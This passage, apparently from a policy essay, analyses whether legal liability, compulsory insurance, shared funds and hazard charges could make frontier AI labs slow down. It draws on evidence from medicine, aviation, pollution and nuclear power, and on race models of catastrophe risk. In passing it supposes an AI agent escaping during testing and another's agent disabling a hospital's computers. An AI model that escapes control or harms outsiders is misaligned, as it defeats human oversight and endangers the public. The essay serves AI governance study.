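Insurers can influence how careful a lab is by inspecting it, insisting on a month of testing, making it pay the first part of any loss, and refusing a claim if it broke the policy's conditions. In Weil's version, a lab couldn't release a model unless an insurer offered it an affordable policy or its investors put up enough money to cover the risk. But Trout also cites critics who found that insurers in other industries underpriced risks to win customers and encouraged companies to tick boxes or hide information.

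The law could require labs to hold a minimum amount of money instead. This keeps a lab's own money at risk, so it may work better than insurance when insurers can't see how careful a lab is. But Shavell shows that the requirement also excludes people whose activity is worth more than the expected harm. A $50bn requirement would probably let Google and Anthropic continue while shutting out most startups, including careful ones.

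Current insurance covers little of the catastrophic risk. Trout says policies almost certainly exclude losses from warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. They also limit the payment for a single claim. Still, insurance doesn't have to cover the whole harm to change a lab's decision. If our lab bought $20bn of cover, and the insurer adjusted the premium for the delay, waiting would save the lab 1% of $30bn, or $300m, which is enough to make it wait.

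Trout wants a compulsory insurance scheme that covers only catastrophes and encourages one specialist insurer for the few major developers. Ideally this insurer would be a mutual, owned by its customers. A single insurer would not need to underprice risks to beat competitors, and it would get more of the benefit from any safety research it paid for. He would not let a lab rely on a pure captive, an insurer that belongs to the company it covers and so leaves the risk with that company.

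Even a specialist insurer would find it hard to set the right price. No insurer has records showing whether a month of testing reduces the chance of a disaster that has never happened. A sole insurer would also have a lot of power over the industry. If it required every lab to wait a month before release, it would in effect be setting a common rule on pace.

### The state as insurer of last resort

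Trout also suggests that the government could insure labs against disasters too large for private insurers to cover, and charge each lab according to its risk. There would be no payout after extinction, so the premium for that risk would in effect be a tax equal to the expected harm. The government could spend the money on safety research or on dealing with other disruption from AI.

This is the most direct way to put a price on extinction, because it doesn't depend on a warning, a lawsuit or any survivors. But at the same $10m per life, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would cost a lab $80bn, nearly as much as Anthropic raised in its record share sale. At one in 100,000 the premium would be $800bn, so few labs could release anything, and charging the full price would be much the same as a ban.

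Officials would also have to set the premium before anything had gone wrong. Weil thinks a tax on AI risk would be difficult because outsiders can't easily measure how much a lab's decision adds to the danger, the way they can for a tonne of carbon dioxide. He prefers to wait for a specific failure. Waiting gives the jury more information but doesn't help if the first serious failure is the catastrophe.

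If the state charges too little for insurance, it may encourage risk. Shavell describes research on banks that assumes government deposit insurance costs a risky bank no more than a safe one. A bank then has a reason to make risky loans, since the public bears part of the losses. A lab with cheap public insurance would have a similar reason to release a dangerous model.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited the liability of American nuclear operators and required them to insure themselves up to the limit, while the public took on the risk of larger losses. Weil opposes copying this arrangement for AI. He argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody knows how to do that for an arbitrarily capable AI system. A cap on liability would reduce a lab's incentive to find out how.

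### Making rivals share the bill

Under shared residual liability, a lab's competitors would together pay the damages that the lab couldn't. Friedman bases the idea on state funds that take over when an insurer fails. Each AI company's share would depend on its risk, estimated from measures such as computing power, model size and revenue from AI.

Suppose our lab has four competitors that would each pay $10bn of the unpaid $40bn if the lab caused the disaster. If the lab waits a month, each competitor's expected bill falls from $300m to $200m, so together they save $400m.

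The lab still has only $10bn to lose, so its own benefit from waiting remains $100m. But the competitors could pay it another $150m to wait, and everyone would be better off. They could also threaten to stop cooperating with it, or help it fix the weakness for less than $200m. Friedman hopes this shared exposure would lead labs to monitor each other, agree on safety practices and share tools for controlling their models.

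Each competitor saves the same $100m whether or not it helps pay for the delay, so each has a reason to free-ride on the others. A few large companies may be able to solve this by negotiating, but a lab that expects to be paid for waiting has a reason to threaten a careless release.

The lab might also rely on its competitors to rescue it. Friedman's main answer is that competitors should start paying only after the responsible lab has used up its own money. If they started once the lab had paid $5bn, it could lose no more than that, and waiting would save it just $50m. He considers exceptions for a failing lab that might be close to a major safety breakthrough, and suggests that it could repay the others over time.

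Basing each company's share on its size and computing power could discourage very large training runs, but it wouldn't reward careful testing. A lab that spent an extra month looking for weaknesses would pay the same share. Competitors would understand the technical risks better than most regulators, but they would need access to evidence that labs normally keep secret. Outside evaluators might provide that evidence without revealing one lab's designs to another.

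Friedman acknowledges that none of this works if courts seldom hold labs liable. Even with the shared fund, five labs with $10bn each could only just pay for the $50bn disaster, and could not pay for a $1tn one. A catastrophe caused by AI could also reduce the value of every AI company at the moment they had to pay.

Competitors could also use the scheme to hold each other back. A lab gains commercially when its rival releases a model late, so it has a reason to exaggerate the rival's risks. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive an antitrust challenge, and suggests an explicit exemption to remove any doubt. But the meetings where labs negotiate these agreements would also let them agree on slower releases and higher prices. If every lab waited a month, an outsider might not be able to tell whether they were doing it for safety or for profit.

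## What liability has done to safety and innovation in other industries

Courts have decided too few cases against AI labs for anyone to measure whether liability makes labs more careful. Economists have tried to measure its effect in other industries, usually by studying a change in the law that exposed some people or firms to more liability than others. None of these industries closely resembles frontier AI, and some of the results carry over better than others.

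### Doctors and pilots

Most of the evidence comes from medicine, and it is mostly discouraging. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies that compared the quality of care under higher and lower legal risk. The studies variously measured that risk by insurance premiums, past claims or state laws that limit damages.

| Outcome | Studies that found no link | Studies that found some link |
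| --- | --- | --- |
| Births, including injuries to the baby | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths outside obstetrics | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as patient satisfaction | 7 | 5 |

A lab might respond to liability more than a doctor does. *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial in the same issue of the journal, points out that doctors often misunderstand the law and react little to real differences in their legal risk. A frontier lab has lawyers to tell it what it might owe. Most American doctors also have insurance that pays the award, and their premiums depend much more on their specialty and location than on their own record. Shavell's model predicts weak deterrence in that situation. The editorial adds that the review may lean towards finding no effect, because the review pooled subtle legal changes with other measures of risk.

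In other ways, though, medicine should be well suited to liability. Injuries are common, hospitals record them, and a court can ask other doctors what competent care looks like. A court judging an AI catastrophe would have neither a record of many similar cases nor comparable experts to ask about competent practice.

Currie and MacLeod (2008), in *First Do No Harm?*, found a clearer effect in American birth records from 1989 to 2001. Many states had let an injured patient collect the whole award from any defendant who was partly at fault, usually the one with the most money. Mothers had fewer complications and caesareans when states limited this rule, and more of both when states capped damages for pain and suffering. Healthcare Economist's *Tort reform and birth outcomes* (2008) notes, however, that the rise in complications appeared in only some versions of the analysis. The effects of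 both reforms make sense if doctors perform fewer unnecessary operations when they expect to pay for their own mistakes. But Yang, Studdert and Subramanian (2012), in *Does Tort Law Improve the Health of Newborns, or Miscarry?*, found no association between birth outcomes and either premiums or tort reforms.

In an AI case, the lab would often be the defendant with the most money. Limiting each defendant's liability to its own share of the damages might lead a hospital to use a model more carefully, but it would also reduce what the lab expects to pay.

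The legal standard of care may matter more than the size of awards. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, found signs that treatment improved when states expected doctors to meet higher clinical standards, but no sign that it got worse when states capped damages. If labs respond the same way, treating outside audits as part of reasonable care could improve safety more than larger awards would, at least for dangers that auditors know how to test for.

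In private aviation, reducing manufacturers' liability seems to have reduced accidents. A 1994 American law bars product liability claims against the maker of a small aircraft once the aircraft is 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, compared older and newer aircraft before and after the law, using a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003. Once an aircraft passed the cut-off, its chance of an accident in a given year fell by about 11%. The estimate was almost the same for aircraft that turned 18 in the years after the law passed. When the researchers reran the analysis as if the law had passed in 1987, the effect disappeared. Tabarrok's 2013 Marginal Revolution post, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*, gives the published estimate as 13.6%.

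The manufacturers had built these aircraft at least 18 years earlier and could do little to change them, so the improvement came from pilots and owners. Once they could no longer sue the manufacturer, they flew much less at night, retired old aircraft sooner, and were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. The study doesn't show whether liability had made manufacturers design safer aircraft.

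A business that gives an AI agent access to its payroll is in a similar position to a pilot, and might supervise the agent more closely if it couldn't sue the lab. But a patient can't take similar precautions against somebody else's agent disabling her hospital's computers, and harm to outsiders like her is the main reason for making labs pay.

Liability may also have kept pilots in older aircraft. In *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, Nelson and Drews (2008) report that manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. They attribute a 90% fall in sales of new aircraft to this increase, and estimate that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Some buyers turned to home-built planes, which crash more often. The recession of the early 1980s probably explains some of the lost sales, so the estimate may be too high.

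Heavy liability for American labs could similarly push users towards free models, or models from developers that an American court can't reach. Keeping people on older models is less clearly dangerous than keeping them in older aircraft, because new aircraft are usually safer, while a new frontier model may be able to do more harm.

### Firms that left others to pay

Two studies of pollution test the theory that a firm takes less care when it can't, or needn't, pay for all the harm it causes. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) studied a Texas rule that stopped oil and gas producers from using bankruptcy to escape clean-up costs. The rule required each producer to have a bond, a form of insurance that pays for the clean-up if the producer doesn't. Insurers priced each bond according to the producer's finances and safety record (American Economic Association, *Risky business*,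 2019). The rule took effect in March 2002, but it applied to each producer only from its next licence renewal, in a month the state had assigned. Boomhower could therefore compare producers that already needed a bond with similar ones that didn't yet.

| Measure | Before the rule | After the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest fifth of producers leaving the industry in a year | 16.5% | 28.3% |
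| Largest fifth of producers leaving the industry in a year | 7.0% | 7.1% |
| Unplugged wells that departing producers abandoned each month | About 16 | About 3 |

Violations of the state's rules fell by about 23%, and the smallest four-fifths of producers cut their output by about 5%, according to Boomhower's online appendix. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

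The Texas oil and gas insurance requirement is the best evidence that compulsory insurance can work, and it affected both how much care firms took and their level of activity. But Texas insurers had thousands of wells to learn from, and plugging one typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. An insurer of AI catastrophes would have no such records. The shift to larger firms might not help in AI either, because the biggest labs are building the most dangerous models, while in Texas the big producers were safer.

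The bonds also didn't solve the problem permanently. Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026) reports that Texas has a record backlog of more than 11,000 wells without a solvent owner. One reason may be that the bonds are too small. Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* found that bonds wouldn't cover the average cost of plugging an abandoned well in 11 of the 13 states studied. Another is that companies can sell a well before they have to pay to plug it. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman's *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* shows that low-revenue wells often pass to firms with lower revenues, and that the new owners are less likely to plug them. An AI lab could do something similar by licensing a risky model to a company with few assets. An insurance requirement would have to apply to whoever controls the model, and the required coverage would have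 to rise as models became more dangerous.

The second study, *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020), examines a 1998 US Supreme Court ruling that made it harder to charge parent companies for cleaning up an insolvent subsidiary's toxic waste. Courts in some regions had already protected parents, so the ruling changed little there, and the study used those regions as a comparison. Its data covered the plants of 6,953 parent companies. Over the five years after the ruling, plants in the regions where parents gained protection put 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground. They also made 15% to 17% fewer pollution-reducing changes to their production processes.

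Output and employment barely changed, so these firms took less care without producing more. Pollution rose mostly at subsidiaries close to insolvency, which supports Trout's view that the richest AI companies are already rich enough to care about ordinary damages. But a rich company could put its riskiest AI research into a subsidiary with little money. If the law then protected the parent from the subsidiary's liabilities, the parent's wealth wouldn't give it a reason to be careful.

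The pollution study probably understates what such protection could do in AI. American factories still had to obey environmental regulations after the ruling, and outsiders could measure what they dumped. A lab's safety work is much harder to observe, and fewer rules would stop the lab from cutting it.

### Would liability stall AI?

Dean Ball, the policy writer who signed the July letter, fears that tort liability could bring the dynamism of the software industry "to a dramatic halt". In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he argues that innovation tends to flourish where the law limits lawsuits, as with Covid vaccines, SpaceX launches, mobile phone masts and social media. Software developers have mostly escaped liability through contracts and because their products rarely cause physical injury. Ball accepts that people who want to change this for AI have a point,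 and he isn't sure how much longer AI developers should keep that protection.

His examples show that innovation can thrive without much liability, but not that liability would have prevented it. Viscusi and Moore compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s and found that those with higher liability costs generally spent more on research relative to their sales. The average level of liability increased this spending by about 15%, and only very high levels reduced it. Companies can respond to the threat of damages by designing safer products, which takes research. The result may also arise partly because inventive companies sell riskier products and so pay more for insurance.

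Medical implants are a better example for Ball. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after problems with its products. Patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants and had far more money. Other suppliers of polymers and silicone feared lawsuits too, and a growing number stopped selling to implant makers. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) examined American medical device patents from 1985 to 1995. After 1990, patenting of implants fell by 36% relative to other devices, even though the study excluded jaw and breast implants, which were at the centre of the lawsuits.

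In 1998, Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost society at least $4.1bn a year. They do not subtract the benefit of fewer failed implants.

Like DuPont, a frontier lab sells a general-purpose input to thousands of other companies, many of which couldn't pay a large judgment. If a small company's medical chatbot injured patients, the patients would have good reason to sue the lab that supplied the model, and the lab might then refuse medical customers. Galasso and Luo mention AI as an industry where this could happen.

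However, DuPont's own polymer research didn't suffer, because implants were a very small part of its business. A lab could likewise abandon a few risky uses of its models and keep developing more capable models at the same speed. For anyone who hopes liability will slow frontier development, this is a bigger problem than the one Ball describes. The parallel is weaker if the danger comes from the model itself, because a lab can't avoid liability for an agent that escapes during testing by refusing to sell to hospitals.

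Actual lawsuits have also had fairly narrow effects. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was fighting a major set of lawsuits, it was about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new product of the same type. Its other product lines continued as before, its patenting didn't slow, and applications recovered soon after the litigation ended. Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones.

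The lawsuits led to safer devices, not only to fewer of them, which is encouraging. But the litigation lasted about seven years on average. An AI lab could release many generations of models in that time, so a safer design introduced after the verdict might come too late to matter. Galasso and Luo add that lawyers advise companies to think carefully before redesigning a product during litigation, because plaintiffs may use the change to suggest that the original was defective. A lab that followed this advice might delay fixing a dangerous model.

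The same study supports the case for disclosure. For 20 years, the US medical device regulator collected some reports of injuries and malfunctions in a non-public database. Lawsuits were less likely when reports went there instead of into the public database. Secret incident reports about AI, such as those California's emergency office receives, could similarly leave victims unaware that they have a claim.

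Supporters of liability also have a more basic reply to Ball, that the law is supposed to deter some innovation. If a model would do more harm than good, society is better off when the threat of damages stops its release. Boomhower found something like this in Texas, where some of the production that stopped may have done society more harm than good.

The reply is right in principle, but liability can make a company too cautious when other people receive most of the benefit, as van der Merwe and colleagues warn. DuPont earned little from selling polymer for a heart valve, however valuable the valve was to the patient, so it had reason to stop supplying the polymer even when the valve was worth making. Liability would be less likely to have this effect on frontier labs if it were heaviest for dangers that the lab itself creates and can control, and lighter where another company makes the important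 decisions.

### Nuclear power under a cap

Nuclear power is the nearest precedent for an industry whose accidents could cost more than any company can pay. The Price-Anderson Act limits liability, but it also makes operators contribute to a large fund. Under the terms in force in 2024:

- The operator of a large reactor site buys about $500m of liability insurance from a pool of private insurers.
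- If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country can owe about $158m for each of its reactors, payable over several years.
- When this money runs out, at roughly $16bn in total, the industry owes nothing more, and Congress decides whether to provide further compensation.

In a serious accident, operators also have to give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't need to prove negligence. The insurance covers suppliers as well as operators. In the 1950s, reactor makers were unwilling to risk unlimited claims, much as the polymer suppliers were in the 1990s.

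The second layer is a working example of Friedman's shared liability, since each operator pays for accidents at the others' plants. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, operators set up an institute that inspects and grades their plants, which is the kind of mutual monitoring Friedman hopes for. But shared liability may have had little to do with it. Operators had an even stronger reason to monitor each other, because another accident could have turned the public and the government against every reactor.

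Nobody can tell from the American record whether the cap made reactors less safe, because every commercial operator has had the same protection. Insurers paid about $71m after Three Mile Island, and no accident has reached the second layer. Reactors also need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps inspectors at the plants and can order a shutdown. Japan's uncapped liability didn't prevent Fukushima, so removing the cap is not enough to prevent accidents.

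American regulators approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012, even though the cap should, in theory, encourage companies to build too many reactors. High building costs, weak demand for electricity and slow licensing evidently mattered more than protection from lawsuits. This suggests that licensing could slow AI even if labs had a liability cap, which is roughly what Sacks fears. A cap also wouldn't necessarily produce the rapid progress that Ball wants to protect.

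A shared fund might be easier to organise among a few frontier labs than among the owners of more than 90 reactors. Five labs could match the $16bn American nuclear fund if each promised a little over $3bn. But $16bn is only about a tenth of what the Japanese government estimates Fukushima has cost, and about a thousandth of what the pandemic cost the United States.

The licensing half of the arrangement would be harder to copy because, as Weil says, safety is much better understood for reactors than for AI. Nuclear operators also faced much less pressure to hurry than AI labs do. For decades most American utilities were local monopolies that could pass approved safety costs on to their customers. A utility that shut a reactor for an extra inspection had to buy replacement power, but its customers couldn't switch to a competitor that had skipped the inspection.

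## Why a lab that pays for its harms may still race

A frontier lab has two motives for going too fast. It ignores much of the harm its speed could do to other people, and it wants to stay ahead of competitors, who can take its customers by releasing a model sooner. Having to pay damages makes the lab count that harm, but it doesn't make the lead any less valuable.

### The month's delay when customers can leave

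In the example of the month's delay, waiting cost the lab $200m and prevented $500m of expected harm, so a lab that always had to pay for its harms would wait. The $200m included only a small amount for the lab's lead. Suppose the lead is worth much more, and a lab that waits alone loses another $600m of business to rivals that don't. Waiting would then cost it $800m, which is more than the $500m of harm it would prevent, so the lab releases the model today even though it expects to pay for all the harm.

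Rivals gain the $600m this lab loses, so it isn't a cost to society. Even if we count the other $200m as a social cost, the delay is worthwhile because it prevents $500m of harm.

| | The lab waits alone | Its rivals wait too |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real cost of the month | $200m | $200m |
| Business lost to rivals | $600m | $0 |
| Expected damages saved under full liability | $500m | $500m |
| Result of waiting for the lab | Loses $300m | Gains $300m |

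The lab's liability is the same in both columns, but it waits when its rivals wait because none of them can then take its customers. This example simplifies what happens when customers switch labs. They may get a worse model, and if the rival's model is more dangerous, switching increases the expected harm.

A court could try to offset the value of the lead with larger awards. In this case, any award above 1.6 times the harm ($800m ÷ $500m) would make the lab wait. But the lab ought to wait whenever a month's delay prevents more than $200m of harm, and that takes awards of four times the harm ($800m ÷ $200m). The lab would then owe $200bn after a $50bn disaster, which few labs could pay. Awards that large would also apply to the 2% risk that remains after the delay, so the lab would face $4bn of expected damages for $1bn of expected harm. It would scrap a model worth $3bn to it, which would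 be a mistake unless at least two-thirds of that value was business taken from rivals.

People competing for a prize seem to accept large risks to themselves. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired online participants as rival technology companies and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved the company one step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of the game's currency. However, a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk of a setback rose with the number of times the player had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

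Unsafe choices stayed common even when the maximum risk was 90%, and their frequency didn't differ significantly between the 60% and 90% groups. The most reliable predictor of an unsafe choice was the opponent having just made one. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks. The prize probably explains much of this. In a nine-round race, the average length, two players who always choose safely get 59 units each. A player who makes one unsafe choice against a safe opponent wins outright unless they lose everything, which has only a 10% chance of happening even in the riskiest version. That player can expect about 99 units.

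The setback resembles full liability in that the player who took the risk suffered the loss, but nobody else could get hurt. Every player also had a rival, so the experiment can't measure how much more safely people would have played without one. The findings about opponents and falling behind also came from analyses the researchers hadn't planned.

### Gan's race between three labs

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses an illustrative model to separate the two motives. The model has three labs going through a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research and keeps to that share throughout. Safety research always gets 5%, and customers get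 the rest.

In a worked example by the AI Futures Project, if the labs spend 50% on research, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs choose, so even a lab that does very little research eventually finishes.

Hazard is the rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that it hasn't happened yet. Adding it up over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard *H*. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*H*), so an *H* of about 1.39 means a 75% chance. Half the hazard comes from having powerful models in use, and half from training stronger ones whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research reduces both, and a year of it cuts the hazard at every later stage by about 64%.

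Each lab tries to maximize its payoff:

*U* = exp(−*H*) × exp(−*rT*) × (*B* + *pΠ*)

- exp(−*H*) is the chance that no lab causes a catastrophe. If one does, all three labs lose everything.
- exp(−*rT*) reduces the payoff for finishing late. *T* is the number of months the lab takes, and *r* is a discount rate of 0.25% a month.
- *B* is what the lab is worth even if a rival wins the commercial prize.
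- *Π* is the prize, and *p* is the lab's chance of winning it, which rises if the lab finishes before its rivals.

Gan assumes that *π*, the prize's share of the industry's total value, is one half. Finishing early gives a moderate advantage. A lab that finishes a year ahead of two tied rivals wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three finish together.

The "value of a month", *V*, is how much the cumulative hazard, *H*, falls if the labs slow down enough to finish a month later. When they race at 50% research, *V* is 8.3%, so *H* falls by 0.083. The extra safety knowledge removes about 10.8%, but another month of exposure to dangerous models adds back 2.6% (the figures don't add up exactly because of rounding). *V* shrinks as the labs slow down, so at some point another month is no longer worth its cost.

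Under a common rule, all three labs finish a month later. Each loses 0.25% of its payoff to the delay, but none falls behind the others. If the labs choose the rule that maximizes their joint profit, they keep slowing down until *V* = *r*.

A lab deciding for itself gets less from slowing down and gives up more. Its own models create only a third of the industry's hazard, so finishing a month later lowers *H* by *V*/*N*, where *N* is the number of labs. It loses the same 0.25% to the delay. Its chance of winning the prize also falls from 33.3% to about 31.7%, which costs it another 2.5% of its payoff. Gan writes this loss as *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*, where *κ* is 0.075 and measures how much the prize depends on arriving early. The lab stops slowing down when

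*V*/*N* = *r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*

Multiplying both sides by *N* gives the condition for racing labs:

*V* = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

With Gan's numbers, this is 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 0.75% + 7.5%. The total, about 8.3%, is 33 times the 0.25% at which a common rule stops, so a racing lab refuses a month of delay unless the delay removes 33 times as much hazard as the three labs would jointly require.

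### If every lab counted the full hazard

A racing lab puts its rivals' payoffs at risk as well as its own, but it considers only its own. Gan calculates what would happen if it considered all three labs' payoffs, or if the prize no longer depended on speed. The 37 months in the table is derived from his formula for the finishing date, and he states the other durations directly.

| What the labs do | They slow down until | Research share | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
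| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race | *V* = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* = 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Count the full hazard, but still compete for the prize | *V* = *r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N* = 2.75% | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
| Count only their own losses, with no prize for speed | *V* = *Nr* = 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Follow a common rule | *V* = *r* = 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

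Making each lab count the full hazard it adds closes about 61% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule (42 of 69 percentage points). In a version where racing carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, this closes about 80% of the gap, reducing the risk to about 8%, compared with 4% under a common rule.

This is fairly good news for supporters of liability. Even without an agreement, labs that counted the full hazard would take twice as long to finish as racing labs. They would also be safer than labs under a weak common rule. Gan finds that the best rule that delays the finish by no more than 12 months leaves a 47% risk. But the comparison assumes that labs count the full hazard, and ordinary damages can't make them do that for a catastrophe that ruins them.

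The ignored hazard's 61% share of the gap also depends on removing it first. Once the prize no longer depends on speed, making labs count the full hazard lowers the risk only from 12% to 6%, which is 9% of the original gap. The two motives reinforce each other because a lab that counts a third of the harm acts as if its gains from speed were three times as large. The contest's share of the gap, averaged over both orders of removal, is 65% when racing carries a 75% risk but only 44% when it carries a 25% risk.

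### One careful lab, or several audited ones

A lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule. If one of Gan's three labs cuts its research to the 0.06% that a common rule would set, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the improvement from applying the same limit to all three. The rivals slow down because each now has an almost even chance of winning the prize, so another month's lead adds proportionally less to its expected winnings. In markets where the prize is smaller, a little restraint by one lab can make its rivals speed up.

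Anthropic's six-week delay is one such case of restraint, and the injunction that Florida wants against OpenAI would have a similar effect.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord. The accord doesn't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from going faster. Audits could reduce the risk in other ways, such as by making labs do more safety research. But if every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, racing labs would also raise their research from 50% to 75%, and the risk would fall only to 54%. Under a common rule with the same safety share, the risk would be 4%.

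A lab can spend 75% on research and 25% on safety, with nothing left for customers, only because labs in Gan's model earn no money from customers during the takeoff. The direction of the result is more believable than its size. If audits made safety research more productive instead, labs would race faster and undo 26% to 34% of the improvement. Courts that treated the accord's audits as part of reasonable care would probably face the same problem, since a lab could pass every audit and still race.

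More competitors make the race worse. In Gan's model, two labs spend 11% on research and run a 53% risk, while four spend 95%, the most they can, and run an 81% risk. This complicates the case for breaking up the largest AI companies, which Khan wants Congress to consider. Gan gives each additional lab its own computing power, which a break-up would not do. However, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) divides a fixed pool of resources among more firms and also finds that they shift resources from safety to speed.

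### A charge large enough to outweigh the lead

Even if labs race partly for the prize, a large enough charge on hazard could slow them to the pace a common rule would set. Gan doesn't work out how large the charge would have to be, and the calculation below extends his model.

Let *k* be how many times over a lab counts the hazard that its speed adds to its own payoff. With no charge, *k* is 1, and if the lab counts its two rivals' losses as well, *k* is 3. The lab now stops slowing down when

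*kV*/*N* = *r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*

which means that *V* = (*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*)/*k*. A common rule stops at *V* = *r*, so the charge has the same effect when

*k* = (*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*)/*r* = 8.25%/0.25% = 33

The lab must therefore count 33 times as much of the hazard as it would on its own. That is 11 times the combined loss to all three labs, so charging it for all the harm it does to the industry is not nearly enough.

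Gan leaves out everyone outside the industry. Suppose a catastrophe cost the public ten times as much as it cost the three labs combined. A lab that paid for all the harm would have a *k* of 33 and would go no faster than under Gan's common rule, so full liability could slow the race as much as the labs would jointly choose. But a rule that also counted the public's losses would set an even slower pace, unless the public gained a lot from having the models sooner. To slow the labs to that pace, the charge would again have to be 11 times the total harm, because the labs would still be competing for the prize.

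The right multiple also depends on how dangerous the race is. If racing carries a 25% risk, the same calculation gives about 7 instead of 33. Whoever set the charge would have to choose between those figures before anyone knew the true risk.

A lab would have to pay the charge before any catastrophe, because in Gan's model a catastrophe leaves it with nothing more to lose, however large the multiple. The charge would have to be a fee or an insurance premium paid during development, or near-miss damages if there was a warning in time.

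At the offer price, investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5tn. If its payoff in the model were that large, finishing a month earlier would be worth 2.75% of it, or about $41bn. At the pace of the common rule, the lab already counts about $1.25bn of added hazard to itself, so the charge would have to make up the remaining $40bn. Anthropic's reserves and share sale proceeds would cover about five of these monthly charges. An official who could measure hazard well enough to set the charge could probably also set the pace directly.

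*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches an even bleaker result. It models two competitors racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which can do any intellectual work that people can. A competitor may deploy AGI even though it expects to lose money, because it expects to lose more if its rival deploys instead. In an invented example, AGI is worth $1tn to whoever deploys it safely, costs $100bn to finish, and has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs each competitor $10tn. A competitor that deploys expects 0.9 × $1tn − 0.1 × $10tn − $0.1tn, a loss of $200bn. If it lets its rival deploy, it faces the same 10% risk with no chance of the prize, and expects to lose $1tn. If the catastrophe were twice as costly, both expected losses would grow by $1tn, and the competitor would still deploy. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues similarly find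 that, above a certain market size, firms race even though they expect to lose by reaching AGI.

Tan's result depends on the assumption that a lab makes no one safer by holding back, because its rival will deploy an equally dangerous system anyway. In Gan's model, each lab that slows down removes some of the hazard. Reality probably lies between the two, and closer to Tan's assumption when two labs are nearly level and about to finish.

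Tan would make a competitor put down a deposit before deployment and lose it for deploying without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice what the catastrophe would cost one competitor, or $20tn in the invented case, to make the competitor as cautious as someone who cared about both sides' losses. He accepts that no company or government could pay this for a global catastrophe, but says a smaller deposit would still help, especially with disasters that people survive. However, this penalty is more like a fine than tort damages, because it can apply before anyone is harmed.

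Making the lead less valuable may be easier. If the loser received half of the prize, the competitors in Tan's model would have no reason to rush. Gan finds a similar effect when all labs publish their capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, and each lab's research raises the danger equally for everyone, so the labs slow to the pace a common rule would set. He acknowledges that real labs publish late and keep some research private, which restores some of the competition.

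### How far to trust the model

Gan infers how much labs value a lead rather than measuring it. He assumes that they spend 50% of their computing power on research and calculates how strong the contest must be to make that worthwhile. This attributes to the contest all the speed that discounting and ignored hazard can't explain. But a lab might also go fast because its leaders think the danger is small. In Gan's model, labs that put the risk of racing below about 12% would spend more than half of their computing power on research even with no prize for speed. He cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gives a 5% to 10% chance of catastrophe, although those estimates don't assume a takeoff at full speed. If lab leaders hold similar views, the contest matters less than his main figures suggest.

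The 18 months, the 75% and the value of the prize are also illustrative, not estimated from data. If the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, 50% research is never the labs' best choice, however strong the contest is.

The labs in the model can't change their safety effort in response to a charge, although a real lab might find it cheaper to do more safety research than to slow down. They also can't adjust their research share as the race develops. In another model that Gan cites, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh find that a high enough risk can rule out perpetual racing.

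Gan's common rule maximizes the labs' joint profit rather than social welfare. It leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, which makes the rule too fast, and what patients or customers lose by waiting longer for better models, which makes it too slow. A research share of 0.06% is close to a pause, and few people now calling for pacing have asked for anything that severe. The 6% figure is therefore a useful benchmark for how much competition adds to the risk, but not a policy target.

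### Rivals a court can't reach

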